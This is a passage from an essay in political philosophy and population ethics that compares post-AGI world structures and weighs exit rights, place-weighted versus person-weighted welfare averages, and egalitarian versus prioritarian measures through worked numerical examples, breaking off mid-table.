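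A right to leave also does little for people who have no right to enter somewhere else. If A, B and C all refused migrants, the billion people in D would be stuck even if D let them leave. Alexander lets communities turn people away but requires the capital, which UniGov runs, to take anyone. A large enough group can also settle empty land. As he admits, Earth has no vast frontier like that, so for many people the capital would be the only way out. The guarantee would then be only as good as life in the capital, which a billion arrivals might make much worse.

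Requiring every region to admit a share of migrants would spread the burden, but it could destroy the communities that Nozick and Alexander wanted to make possible. A village founded by recovering alcoholics would lose its purpose if it had to accept heavy drinkers. Placing the requirement on large, mixed regions and exempting small communities with a particular purpose would avoid most of this damage. But the exemption would not persuade the inhabitants of A to accept the requirement, since they have the most to lose from crowding and may have the power to refuse.

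AI could make a border very hard to cross. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, everyone wears a bracelet that allows the AI to watch, sedate or execute them. A regional tyrant could use the same device to keep people in without a wall. Milder tools might work nearly as well. Officials whose AI read every message could learn that a family planned to leave, then use an unpaid debt as a pretext to stop them or delay a passport. They could also let sick people leave while keeping surgeons in. UniGov's threat to burn the city would deter officials from doing this only if UniGov found out, and carrying out the threat would also kill people who wanted to leave. Inspecting the border system's records would be more humane, but a government could keep its real decisions elsewhere.

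People might also sign away their right to leave. Nozick thought that someone who had agreed by contract to remain in a community could be held to it. Bader replies that this conflicts with the purpose of the framework, because a member who now wants to leave is no longer in the community that suits them best. This conflict would matter much more with highly persuasive AI, because a regime could ask every eighteen-year-old to promise to stay for life and use an AI with intimate knowledge of each one to persuade them.

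Digital minds raise the hardest cases. Tegmark imagines a vindictive psychopath who legally obtains an upload, a digital copy of a person's mind, and tortures it in a virtual world. Nobody knows whether such a copy would be conscious. If it were, it could suffer more intensely and for longer than any human body allows, and the original person's freedom would not help it. Whoever controls the computer could pause the copy whenever it tried to leave, prevent it from learning that it had rights, or release one copy and keep another.

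A right to leave would therefore have to belong to each copy separately. Each copy would need enough running time to consider the choice, and someone would have to search computers for minds that the computers' owners had not declared. Admission would be difficult too, since one emigrant could be copied into a million after arriving. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* concludes that it is unclear what would count as exit in a world inhabited mainly by digital minds.

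### Who could keep every door open

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay that takes Alexander's world as a model, describes UniGov as having a very narrow mandate to make every society respect the right to leave. But even a narrow mandate can require great power. UniGov has to send a teacher to every child, collect taxes, and maintain an army that can defeat any community. If there are digital minds, it also needs access to every data centre. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that nobody can leave the body that enforces everyone's right to leave.

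A world is multipolar only if no single agency could overrule the people who run a region. UniGov can overrule them on war, pollution, schooling and exit. Its restraint on other matters is a choice, or at best a constitutional promise, because an army that can burn a city for holding an emigrant could also burn it for other reasons. The Archipelago is therefore closer to a singleton than its variety makes it seem. Its communities have far more say than they would under Tegmark's AI, but they could not defeat UniGov if it became abusive.

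Dividing the guarantor's power might reduce this danger. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a federal system of AI governance in which people, states, companies and AI systems check one another. Such a system might also oversee a guarantor of exit. But the design relies on the institutions of liberal democracies, and the paper leaves authoritarian states, whose people are most likely to need a way out, for separate study.

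Several powers could instead sign a treaty to open their borders and act together against any power that closed its own. No single member would rule, so the world would remain multipolar. If D were small, A and B could stop trading with it until it let people leave. If D were as strong as they are, forcing its borders open could start a war that killed more people than it freed, and A and B might reasonably decide not to try.

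To guarantee that people can leave every region, including the strongest, some body must be able to defeat any region. If that body can act without the regions' consent, the world is no longer multipolar. If it needs the consent of most regions, it may be able to free people from a weak or unpopular tyranny, but probably not from one that the other regions are afraid to offend.

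## Counting people or counting places

If nobody can force every region to let its people leave, a divided world may continue to contain places like D. To compare that world with another, we have to decide whether to count each person once, wherever they live, or each place once, however many people live there. The two methods give different results for the four-region world, as they do when economists measure world inequality.

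### Three measures of world inequality

In *Global Income Inequality in Numbers* (2013), Milanovic distinguishes three measures that people often confuse. The unweighted measure compares countries' average incomes and counts each country once, so Luxembourg matters as much as China. The weighted measure also uses national averages but weights each country by its population. The individual measure compares people's actual incomes, whatever country they live in.

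From about 1980 to 2000, the unweighted measure rose while the weighted one fell. Rich countries grew faster on average than poor ones, but China and India, which were poor and populous, grew very fast. Milanovic calls the resulting graph "the mother of all inequality disputes", because critics of globalisation could cite the rising line and its supporters the falling one.

An invented example shows how both sides can be right:

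| Country | People (millions) | Average income before | Average income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1 | 100 | 150 |
| Small and poor | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Also small and poor | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Large and poor | 17 | 10 | 30 |

The unweighted Gini index rises from 52 to 55 because two of the three poor countries have fallen further behind. The weighted index drops from 29 to 22 because 17 of the 19 million people in poor countries live in the one that is catching up. It is reasonable to treat each country as one trial when studying whether poor countries tend to catch up, so that a small country's failure is as informative as a large country's success. A measure of how unequal people's lives are needs at least to weight countries by population, and preferably to use individual incomes.

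The timing of the split is less certain than its cause. Paul and Sumner, in a post for the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, estimate that the unweighted index fell from about 60 in 1990 to 52 in 2015. If it rose in the 1990s, as Milanovic found, it must have fallen by even more afterwards. Different data may explain part of the disagreement. Paul and Sumner used recent World Bank data, while Milanovic's series starts decades before household surveys existed in much of the world, so its early years must depend on national output.

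Both accounts find that the weighted measure has stopped falling, though Paul and Sumner date this to about 2015 and Milanovic (2024), in *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, to 2018. Paul and Sumner also found that without China and India the weighted index would have risen from about 55 in 1990 to over 62 in 2024. The two countries still belong in the measure because they hold a third of humanity, but the improvement it recorded did not extend to most places.

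### The four-region world by head and by place

The average view, which ranks worlds by welfare per person, gives the four-region world 36 and the uniform world 35. The four-region world's place average, which counts each region once, is (90 + 60 + 20 − 40) / 4 = 32.5, so the uniform world is better by that measure. The averages differ because D has a tenth of the people and C has half, but each is one of the four regions.

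The place average also changes even if only the borders change. Suppose half of A sets up its own government and AI systems, and everyone there still lives at 90. There are now five regions, and the place average is 44. The table adds other changes, including one in which the people of C no longer exist.

| World | Welfare per person | Place average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform world | 35 | 35 |
| Four-region world | 36 | 32.5 |
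| A splits into two equal states | 36 | 44 |
| D splits into two equal states | 36 | 18 |
| C annexes D, and no life changes | 36 | 53.3 |
| C and its people disappear | 52 | 36.7 |

Dividing A into enough pieces would bring the place average arbitrarily close to 90, and dividing D would bring it close to −40. The annexation is the most troubling case because the place average rises by more than 20 points while a billion people still live at −40. It rises because their misery is now part of a larger region's average.

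Even if we fixed the borders in advance, the place average would still count people unequally. Giving everybody in D one extra point raises the average by a quarter of a point, and so does giving everybody in C one extra point, although C has five times as many people. Each person in D therefore counts five times as much as each person in C. Being worse off might justify giving people in D extra weight, but they get it because D has a smaller population. If C had one billion people and D had five billion, the extra weight would go to people in C.

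Suppose the people of D traded quality of life with a billion people in C. The world would contain as many lives at each level as before. But D would average 20 and C 8, so the place average would rise from 32.5 to 44.5. It is hard to see why the world would be better just because a different billion people, in a more populous region, were suffering.

Counting people avoids these problems, but the last row of the table is as awkward for the average across people as for the average across places. Five billion people with lives at 20, which were a little good for them, have disappeared, and both averages have risen. The total has fallen from 360 billion points to 260 billion. Someone who is sure that people are the right unit must therefore still choose between the average and the total.

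### Adding up the averages

Most philosophers who write about populations of different sizes prefer some kind of sum of welfare. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, defends a compromise. A huge total could mean that a population's members live well or only that there are very many of them, whereas a high average shows that the population is generally flourishing. Grill adds that we hope the people born in 2100 will have good lives, but we don't hope there will be many of them.

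Grill's rule takes the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in each year and adds up the averages:

value = average for year 1 + average for year 2 + … + average for the last year

Under Grill's rule, doubling the number of equally good lives in a given year makes no difference, but extending humanity's future does, provided average welfare is positive. Grill intends the rule only for future lives with positive welfare, and applies it to times but not to places. A footnote cites the philosopher Larry Temkin, who thinks it very good for each period of history to contain many flourishing lives but does not think the same about regions of space.

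Applying the rule to places means adding up the regions' average quality of life. This seems to value every region without ignoring the people in it, but it makes division good in itself whenever life is worth living. The four-region world scores 130. The uniform world scores 140 if it also has four regions, 35 if all its people live under one regime, and 1,400 if they live under forty. If one woman in A declared her garden independent and went on living at 90, the world's score would rise from 130 to 220.

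Grill gives an example in which spreading good lives over time is better. One person at 90 is born in the first year and one at 10 in the second. If a third person, at 90, is also born in the first year, the yearly averages are 90 and 10, which sum to 100. If the third person is born in the second year instead, the averages are 90 and 50, which sum to 140. Grill finds this plausible because it seems better for every generation to do well than for one epoch to be tragic.

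A rule that adds up the average welfare of each region can favour concentrating misery. Suppose two people have a welfare of 10 and one has a welfare of 90. If the two at 10 live together in one region and the person at 90 lives in another, the averages are 10 and 90, and the sum is 100. If one of the two lives with the person at 90 instead, the averages are 50 and 10, and the sum is 60. A rich region could therefore improve the world's score by deporting its poorest residents to a poor region, even if the move changed nobody's welfare.

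*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives a worse case, in which the sum rises although everyone is worse off. Its example uses birth years, but regions work just as well. In the regional version, Jo moves from region 1 to region 2, and all three people in the world end up one point worse off.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kemi | 31, in region 1 | 30, in region 1 |
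| Jo | 21, in region 1 | 20, in region 2 |
| Ines | 11, in region 2 | 10, in region 2 |
| Average of region 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average of region 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

Jo's welfare was below the average in the region she left and is above the average in the one she joined, so both averages rise. Statisticians call this the Okie paradox, after a joke by the comedian Will Rogers that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. The place average has the same defect and rises from 18.5 to 22.5, while welfare per person correctly falls from 21 to 20.

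The case is more damaging for places than for birth years, because people move between countries every day, while some philosophers doubt that the same person could have been born at a different time. The paradox also works in reverse. Suppose a nurse whose quality of life is 21 leaves a region where her only neighbour is at 11, and joins someone at 31 in a richer region. The nurse rises to 25 and nobody else's life changes. Her move lowers the average in both places, so the sum of averages drops from 47 to 39, and a government guided by that sum would have a reason to stop her from leaving.

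One fix is to count people in the region where they were born. Jo's move then doesn't change who is in each group, and the sum falls from 37 to 35. But the score would no longer measure how good a region is to live in, since D would score well if everyone born there had escaped to A. The score would also still depend on where the borders ran.

Tarsney and colleagues think every such compromise will fail. They point out that the average view puts everyone in one group, while the total view makes each person a group of one. Any rule that uses groups of intermediate size, and lets people change groups, will sometimes count a change that harms everyone as an improvement. So the problem comes from averaging within groups, however the groups are defined.

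### People whom a choice does not affect

Grill chose separate averages for each year to escape an objection to the ordinary average view, which holds that a new life makes the world better only if it is above the average for everyone who ever lives. Suppose a child would have a quality of life of 40. Among today's ten billion people, who average 36, the child raises the average. But if archaeologists discovered that a hundred billion people in the past had lived at 50, the child would lower it. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that research into ancient Egypt seems irrelevant to whether it is good that a child is born today, and philosophers now call this the Egyptology objection.

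Rules that avoid the objection completely are separable, meaning that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, illustrate this with a parent who can spend money either on a disabled child or on having a second child. The parent's welfare level is 6 either way. If the money is spent on the disabled child, that child's level is 5. If it is spent on having a second child, the disabled child's level is 0 and the second child's is 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead.

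| Euclid's welfare | Average if the parent helps the first child | Average if the parent has a second child |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| −10 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

According to the average view, the parent should help the disabled child if Euclid had a good life and have another child if he had a terrible one. The total view favours having another child by one point, whatever Euclid's life was like. Many people would object to that answer too, so a separable rule can still have unattractive implications.

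Blackorby and colleagues also imagine a group that leaves Earth, loses all contact with it and settles a distant planet after generations in space. They think that if the colonists have to make a major decision of their own, it should not depend on how many people are alive on Earth or how well they live. They add that information about remote or long-dead people is very hard to get, so a rule that requires it would be of little practical use.

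The average view does pass a weaker test. If two worlds have the same number of people, adding the same unaffected people to both never changes which has the higher average. The four-region world would still have a higher average than the uniform world if we included every ancient Egyptian in both. Adding unaffected people can change the ranking only when the worlds have different numbers of people.

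Counting by place escapes only part of the objection. The woman in the independent garden would be unaffected by events in Egypt, but whether a child born in A counts for or against the world would still depend on how well the neighbours live. A child with a life at 40 would lower A's average but raise C's. In D, even a child with a life at −30 would raise the average, which is absurd if the life is bad for the child. Grill's restriction to positive future lives is meant to block this result, but it also means that the rule cannot be used to judge D.

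Tarsney and colleagues argue that Grill avoids only the most literal version of the objection. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child could not have reached the Egyptians alive at the time, or even known about them, so their welfare was no more relevant to her decision than it is to ours. Sharing a region is a better reason for one life to matter when we evaluate another. Tarsney and colleagues accept that inequality between members of one political community, or between trading partners, might matter in a way that inequality between strangers doesn't.

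But relationships don't divide humanity into neat groups. A farmer in C may trade with a merchant in B who has a brother in A, although the farmer and the brother have nothing to do with each other. If we group people by their relationships, the farmer belongs with the merchant and the merchant with the brother, but the farmer doesn't belong with the brother. We can only take an average over a group with clear boundaries, so relationships can't determine whom to average over.

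Separability becomes much more powerful when combined with other conditions. Blackorby and colleagues assume that a rule ranks every pair of worlds consistently and that:

- if nobody is worse off in one world than in another with the same people, and somebody is better off, it is better (Pareto);
- it makes no difference which people have which levels of welfare (anonymity);
- among worlds with the same people, gradual changes in welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking (continuity);
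- for every world there is a critical level, a level of welfare at which one extra person would make the world neither better nor worse.

If the rule must also ignore both the welfare and the existence of unaffected people, only one family of rules is left:

value = the sum, over everyone who ever lives, of g(welfare) − g(c)

Here *c* is the critical level, and *g* is a continuous function that rises with welfare. On the total view, *c* is zero and *g* is equal to welfare. A function that rises more steeply at low levels of welfare gives priority to the worse off.

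The critical level has to be the same for every population. Suppose adding one person at level *c* to a group U leaves things equally good. If we add another group, W, to both options, they remain equally good because W is unaffected. U is also the same in both options, so we can remove it, which leaves W with the extra person exactly as good as W without them. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) points out that a critical level only needs to exist for one population, because independence extends it to all the others.

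These conditions narrow the choice, but anyone who accepts separability still has to decide which lives are good enough to make the world better. With a critical level of 25, the four-region world scores 110 billion and the uniform world 100 billion, the same gap as before. But if C disappeared, the four-region world's score would now rise to 135 billion, whereas on the total view it would fall by 100 billion.

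Someone who rejects the additive family has to give up at least one of the conditions. The average view violates the requirement to ignore unaffected people. The place average violates anonymity, as the trade of fortunes between C and D showed, and also violates Pareto once people can move. Giving up anonymity seems worse, because two people with identical lives can then matter unequally only because they have different numbers of neighbours.

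The average view may also differ less from an additive view than it appears to. If *n* people at level *w* are added to *N* unaffected people who average *z*, the average changes by *n*(*w* − *z*) / (*N* + *n*). When *N* is enormous, this is almost exactly *n*(*w* − *z*) / *N*, so the average view ranks additions as an additive rule with critical level *z* would. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove this in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* and argue that the unaffected population is enormous, since it includes past people and perhaps animals and distant aliens.

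Suppose a town in a large enough world can add either ten people at 50 or three at 90. On the average view, adding the three is better if everyone else averages 36, because 3 × (90 − 36) is more than 10 × (50 − 36). If everyone else averages 20, adding the ten is better, because 10 × (50 − 20) is more than 3 × (90 − 20). So someone who adopts the average view to avoid caring about numbers will end up caring about them, and will still need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

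### A random inhabitant

The economist John Harsanyi argued for counting people by describing someone who must choose between two societies without knowing who they would be in either, but with an equal chance of being anyone. According to Harsanyi, quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a rational person would then judge a society by the arithmetical mean of its members' utilities, because that is the value of the gamble. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, list this as one of three arguments he made for utilitarianism, another of which begins from separability.

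A random inhabitant of the four-region world has a 20 per cent chance of living in A, 20 per cent in B, 50 per cent in C and 10 per cent in D. This gamble has an expected value of 18 + 12 + 10 − 4 = 36. The place average corresponds to a different gamble, which first picks a region at random and then a person within it. It gives a 25 per cent chance of life in D, although only one person in ten lives there. If the thought experiment is meant to make us impartial between people, this second gamble is unfair.

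The political philosopher John Rawls also asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society, but he rejected Harsanyi's answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that they would have no basis for assuming an equal chance of occupying each position. They would also be choosing for their whole lives, with no opportunity to recover a loss, and some outcomes would be too bad to accept. They should therefore pay special attention to the worst position they might occupy. The worst life is at −40 in the four-region world and at 35 in the uniform world, so this reasoning clearly favors the uniform world.

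Rawls also had a deeper objection. A person may sensibly accept a painful year for the sake of ten good ones, because the same person lives through both. But the woman in D gets nothing from the good lives in A, so adding her losses to their gains treats ten billion people as though they were one person.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, replied that choosing by the worst outcome leads to absurd decisions. For example, a world in which everyone lives at 90 except one person, who lives at 34, is worse than the uniform world if judged only by its worst-off member. Such cases are less of a problem for Rawls because he meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society and for broad social groups, but a billion people in D are certainly a broad group.

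If the welfare numbers are based on which gambles a rational person would accept, the −40 already includes the fear of ending up in D, and being cautious about the average of 36 as well would count that fear twice. If they measure only how well each life goes, a rational person could prefer a certain 35 to a gamble worth 36 on average. The welfare scale used here is of the second kind, so Harsanyi's argument doesn't show that the four-region world is better, though it does show that anyone who wants to be impartial should give each inhabitant the same weight.

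Rawls's objection doesn't support the place average either. A cautious chooser would reject the four-region world because a billion people live at −40, whether those people lived in one region or in twenty.

The argument is less useful when populations differ in size. If C disappears, a random inhabitant can expect 52 instead of 36, but only because the gamble leaves out the five billion people who would have lived there. If we include them and count never existing as zero, the expected value falls to 26, and the argument supports the total view. But Blackorby and colleagues deny that coming into existence can be a gain for anyone, since a person who never exists has no interests. The thought experiment can't settle this disagreement, because we have to assume an answer to calculate the expected value.

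### Peoples and cultures as units

A defender of places could reply that all these examples treat a region as only the place where people live. Tarsney and colleagues dismiss the idea that everyone born in a given year could have interests as a group, but they allow that clubs, parties and corporations might have some of the features that make a thing matter morally, such as preferences. A region with its own parliament, courts and shared history is more like a club than like a group of people born in the same year.

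Rawls treated such groups as units. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined representatives of peoples, rather than of individuals, choosing the rules of international relations. A people, in his sense, has a just or at least decent government, and its members have some common sympathies and are willing to deal fairly with other peoples. The representatives would agree that peoples are free and equal, must keep treaties and respect human rights, and should help societies too burdened to maintain decent institutions. The duty to help would end once a society could manage its own affairs.

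Rawls compared two countries that start with equal wealth and population. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a quieter, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls saw no reason to tax it to benefit the second, since both peoples were free to decide for themselves. He concluded that if all societies were internally just, the law of peoples would give no reason to prefer one distribution to another, even if the world's worst-off person did better in it.

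If Rawls is right, the 30-point gap between A and B may reflect the two peoples' choices rather than a flaw in the world. Erasing it would then make self-government pointless, because a people's decisions would no longer affect its own future. This argument gives a much better reason to take places seriously than any average does. It also explains why we might want a small people to have its own laws and an equal vote.

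The argument is weaker for people who had no part in the choice. A child born in the pastoral country did not decide against industry, and may have fewer opportunities throughout her life because her grandparents did. The argument also does not apply to D if D's regime is cruel. Rawls called governments that violate human rights "outlaw states" and thought other peoples could sometimes intervene against them, so he would not have let D's rulers speak for the people they mistreat.

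Equal standing between peoples also doesn't make their welfare count equally. Luxembourg may deserve the same vote as China in the General Assembly, because the vote protects its people from being ignored or dominated by larger states. That reason doesn't support giving the two countries equal weight in a place average, which is supposed to measure how good the world is. Equal weight would imply that a headache in Luxembourg is roughly two thousand times as bad as the same headache in China.

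Some people value cultures for themselves, apart from the welfare of their members. Suppose the last thousand speakers of a language move to A, live better than before, and raise children who speak only A's language. Everyone may be glad they moved, but something has still been lost. Grill suggests testing this intuition by imagining extra people who are exact copies of existing ones. If copies seem less valuable than new and different people with equally good lives, then welfare is not all we care about.

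Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that philosophers who compare populations usually set such values aside by assuming that shared culture and similar goods are the same in every option. That assumption is reasonable when asking whether a couple should have another child, but much less so when comparing a world that has four distinct ways of life with a world that has one.

Suppose each living culture adds *k* billion points to the world's total, and each region of the four-region world has its own culture while the uniform world has only one. The four-region world then scores 360 + 4*k* and the uniform world scores 350 + *k*. If D's culture consists mostly of cruelty and we leave it out, the four-region world still scores 360 + 3*k*. Drawing a border through A would add nothing, because it would not create a new culture. So someone who values cultures for themselves has an extra reason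 to prefer the four-region world, although the place average ranks it below the uniform one.

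## Inequality between places that have no contact

Counting each person once doesn't settle whether the 130-point gap between a life in A and a life in D is bad in itself. Gaps between regions usually do harm. People in the poorer region may feel humiliated, depend on the richer one for medicine or AI systems, or be too weak to refuse its demands. Someone who objects to the gap may be objecting only to these effects. Parfit therefore imagined populations that know nothing of each other, so that a gap between them has no effects.

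### The Divided World

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, the text of a lecture from 1991, describes a world whose two halves are unaware of each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet. He compares two states of this world:

| | Welfare in one half | Welfare in the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal state | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Equal state | 140 | 140 | 140 |

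Some people think the equal state is better, although its average is ten points lower. They might think so because they believe inequality is bad in itself. Parfit calls people with this belief telic egalitarians. Most of them also want people to be better off, so they have to weigh equality against welfare. Parfit sees no principled way to set the weights, but a simple formula shows what is at stake:

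value = average welfare − *k* × average gap

The average gap is the average difference between two people picked at random, and *k* is how much that difference matters. In the unequal state the average gap is 50, because half of all random pairs live on the same side of the ocean. The equal state is therefore better if *k* is above 0.2. The four-region world has an average gap of 39.6, but its average welfare is only one point higher than the uniform world's, so a *k* of 0.03 is enough to make the uniform world better.

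If inequality is bad in itself, it shouldn't matter where or when people live. Telic egalitarians, who hold that it is bad in itself, should regret that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are, even if nobody could have done anything about it.

Other egalitarians object to inequality only between people who are related in some way, such as by belonging to the same community. Many of them are what Parfit calls deontic egalitarians, who object to unjust treatment rather than to unequal outcomes. In the Divided World nobody created the gap or chose to maintain it, so there is no injustice, and deontic egalitarians have no reason to call the unequal state worse. Someone could combine the two positions by holding that inequality is bad in itself, but only between groups in contact. Parfit finds this coherent but implausible, because it would be a strange coincidence if inequality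 were bad in itself only where it can also have its usual bad effects.

Someone can also prefer the equal state without caring about equality at all. Parfit discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent of two can move either to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel called choosing the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit asks whether helping the disabled child would be just as urgent if the child had no siblings. If so, the reason for helping is how badly off the child is, not how the child compares with a sibling.

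This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit compares it to breathing at high altitude. People on a mountain struggle for air because of how high they are, and they would struggle just as much if nobody lived in the valley. Likewise, gains to the people at 100 matter more because 100 is low, whether or not anyone lives at 200.

But prioritarians need not prefer the equal state. Moving to it would give each person in the poorer half 40 points and take 60 from each person in the richer half. For them, this is an improvement only if the points between 100 and 140 matter, on average, more than 1.5 times as much as the points between 140 and 200.

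### Levelling down

Suppose a disaster on the richer side of the ocean brings everyone there down from 200 to 100. Nobody gains, and half the world's people lose half their welfare. But the inequality is gone, so telic egalitarians have to say that the change is good in one respect. Many people object that this is absurd, which Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. In the four-region world, a telic egalitarian would have to say the same of a plague that lowered everyone in A, B and C to −40.

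Telic egalitarians who also value welfare already agree that such a disaster would be terrible overall, so pointing this out does not settle the dispute. Their critics think that nothing about the disaster would be good.

Temkin accepts the implication that a world where only some people are blind is worse in some respect than one where everybody is. But he wouldn't blind anyone, because "Equality is not all that matters," as he writes in a passage Parfit quotes.

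Parfit calls egalitarians moderate if they think that benefits to some people that harm nobody always outweigh the inequality they create. If *k* is 0.3 in the formula above, the unequal state scores 135. That is worse than the equal state, which scores 140, but much better than levelling everyone down to 100. Parfit thinks this position deserves to be taken seriously. If nobody is harmed, inequality can grow a great deal only if somebody gains a great deal, so it is reasonable to expect the gain to outweigh the inequality. But Parfit (2012) denies that moderates escape the objection, because people can rank outcomes correctly and still be wrong about what makes them better or worse.

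Another reply challenges the principle that seems to lie behind the objection, that an outcome can't be worse in any respect if it is worse for nobody. Temkin asks whether it would be bad for the worst murderers to live better than the most benign saints, even if this harmed none of them. The example will persuade only people who think that murderers deserve to suffer. In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit (1996) gives a less contentious example. If we use up the world's resources, people in the distant future will have much worse lives. But our policy will change who is born, so those people would never have existed without it. We still have a reason to avoid this policy, even though it may be worse for nobody.

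Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians need not abandon or seriously revise their view. Parfit thinks the levelling down objection has great force but is not decisive. Without the general principle, the objection depends on a direct conviction that a disaster that helps nobody has no good side. That conviction is easiest to trust when the two populations have no contact. If A used its wealth to arm D's secret police, A's ruin might free the people of D, and it would then have a good side, but only because it helped them.

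### What contact would change

Once ships cross the ocean, people on each side can trade with, help or threaten people on the other. Anyone who thinks equality matters only between people who have some relation to each other has to decide which of these relations count. Political philosophers have long debated this question about existing states.

Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), argued that duties of equality cross borders. Rawls had proposed that inequalities within a society should work to the greatest benefit of its worst-off members. Beitz pointed out that trade and investment had already joined countries in a worldwide scheme of cooperation, and concluded that the principle should apply globally. He thought that even self-sufficient countries should share the benefits of natural resources, since nobody deserves to be born in a place that has more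 of them. In a 1983 essay he said that the argument need not depend on how much countries cooperate.

Michael Blake disagreed in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001). He argued that a state forces people to pay taxes and respect its property laws, and has to justify this to everyone it coerces, including those who do worst under the laws. Blake thought this was why inequality between fellow citizens needs a special defence. In his view, we owe foreigners the conditions for an autonomous life, but not equality.

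Nagel reached a similar conclusion in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). Citizens can demand a justification for the inequalities that result from their state's laws, because the state makes those laws in their name and requires them to obey. Nagel thought trade alone did not create this relation. He thought we have humanitarian duties to people in desperate need anywhere, but that those duties end long before everyone is equally well off.

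If duties of equality depend on trade, advanced AI could end them. Suppose A buys C's manufactured goods until machines in A can make everything more cheaply. Trade stops, C becomes poorer, and A's duty to reduce the gap disappears just as the gap widens. Parfit notices a related problem with some views based on mutual benefit, which give no claim to people who can't contribute, such as some disabled people, children and future generations. Beitz's later position avoids this result.

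Sharing an AI supplier would relate two places in a different way. Suppose a company in A provides the AI systems that run C's hospitals, courts and schools. A's government can order the company to withdraw them, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. For Beitz, this dependence is more evidence of a single economic scheme. Blake would presumably ask whether A uses it to coerce C. Offering C a service it could easily do without is not coercion, but threatening to shut down C's hospitals unless C changes its laws surely is.

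Nagel's position is harder to apply. A doesn't make its laws in the name of the people of C, so on his view they may have no claim to equality even if A controls much of their lives. It seems perverse that a power could owe people less because it never gave them a say. The people of C at least have a complaint about domination, which more welfare wouldn't remove. If A narrowed the gap by raising every life in C from 20 to 60 but kept the power to shut down C's hospitals, it would still dominate C.

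Blake and Nagel discuss what people owe one another, but that doesn't settle which world is better. Someone could agree with them that A has no duty to equalise its welfare with D's and still think the uniform world better. Prioritarians can reach that judgement without any relation between the regions, because in their view a life at −40 is equally bad regardless of who lives elsewhere.

### Priority in numbers

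The economist Anthony Atkinson, in *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970), found a convenient way to express how much an unequal distribution is worth. He asked what income, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. Economists call this the equally distributed equivalent. The method works for welfare too, once we choose a function *g* that rises more slowly as welfare increases:

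*g*(equivalent) = the average of *g*(welfare) over everyone

Take *g* to be the square root of welfare plus 100. The 100 is there because −40 has no ordinary square root.

| Region | Share of people | Welfare plus 100 | Square root | Share × square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 190 | 13.78 | 2.76 |
| B | 0.2 | 160 | 12.65 | 2.53 |
| C | 0.5 | 120 | 10.95 | 5.48 |
| D | 0.1 | 60 | 7.75 | 0.77 |
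| All four | 1 | | | 11.54 |

Squaring 11.54 gives 133.1, and subtracting the 100 leaves 33.1. The four-region world is therefore as good as one where everyone has a welfare of 33.1, so the uniform world, at 35, is better. Inequality lowers the value of the four-region world by the equivalent of 2.9 points per person, which is more than its one-point advantage in average welfare.

With this function, a small gain for someone in D counts about 1.8 times as much as the same gain for someone in A. This is a mild form of priority. In the Divided World it makes the unequal state as good as everyone at 147.5, so the unequal state beats 140. Changing the number added before taking the square root also changes how much priority the worse off get:

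| Number added to welfare | Weight of a small gain in D compared with A | Equivalent for the four-region world |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7 | 30.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 33.1 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 35.3 |

With 500, the four-region world comes out better. So prioritarianism alone doesn't determine which world is better. Parfit says we have to judge how much priority to give the worse off. On the most extreme view, a gain to the worst off outweighs any loss to others, and the uniform world comes out clearly better. Parfit suggests that Rawls's principle is roughly of this kind.

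Prioritarians also have to say what counts as being worse off. Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes strikes the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment would bring so little relief that everyone involved would prefer a holiday. Someone who gives priority to the most urgent needs may still choose the treatment, but someone who gives priority to people whose whole lives go worse should choose the holidays. In the four-region world, each number represents a whole life, so brief agony in A gets no priority over lifelong disadvantage in C.

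### Regional gains and the world's score

If one region improves and the others stay the same, it seems obvious that the world has improved. *Subgroup Consistent Poverty Indices* (James Foster and Anthony Shorrocks, 1991) sets a similar requirement, which economists call subgroup consistency, for measures of poverty. If poverty falls in one part of a population and stays the same in the rest, and nobody moves between them, poverty must fall overall. Otherwise a country could reduce poverty in one province and see its national poverty figure rise.

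Egalitarian formulas can violate it. Set *k* at 0.5 in the formula from the Divided World, and take two regions with two people each:

| | Welfare in region 1 | Welfare in region 2 | Score of region 1 | Score of region 2 | Score of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 and 80 | 50 and 50 | 35 | 50 | 38.8 |
| After | 10 and 120 | 50 and 50 | 37.5 | 50 | 36.9 |

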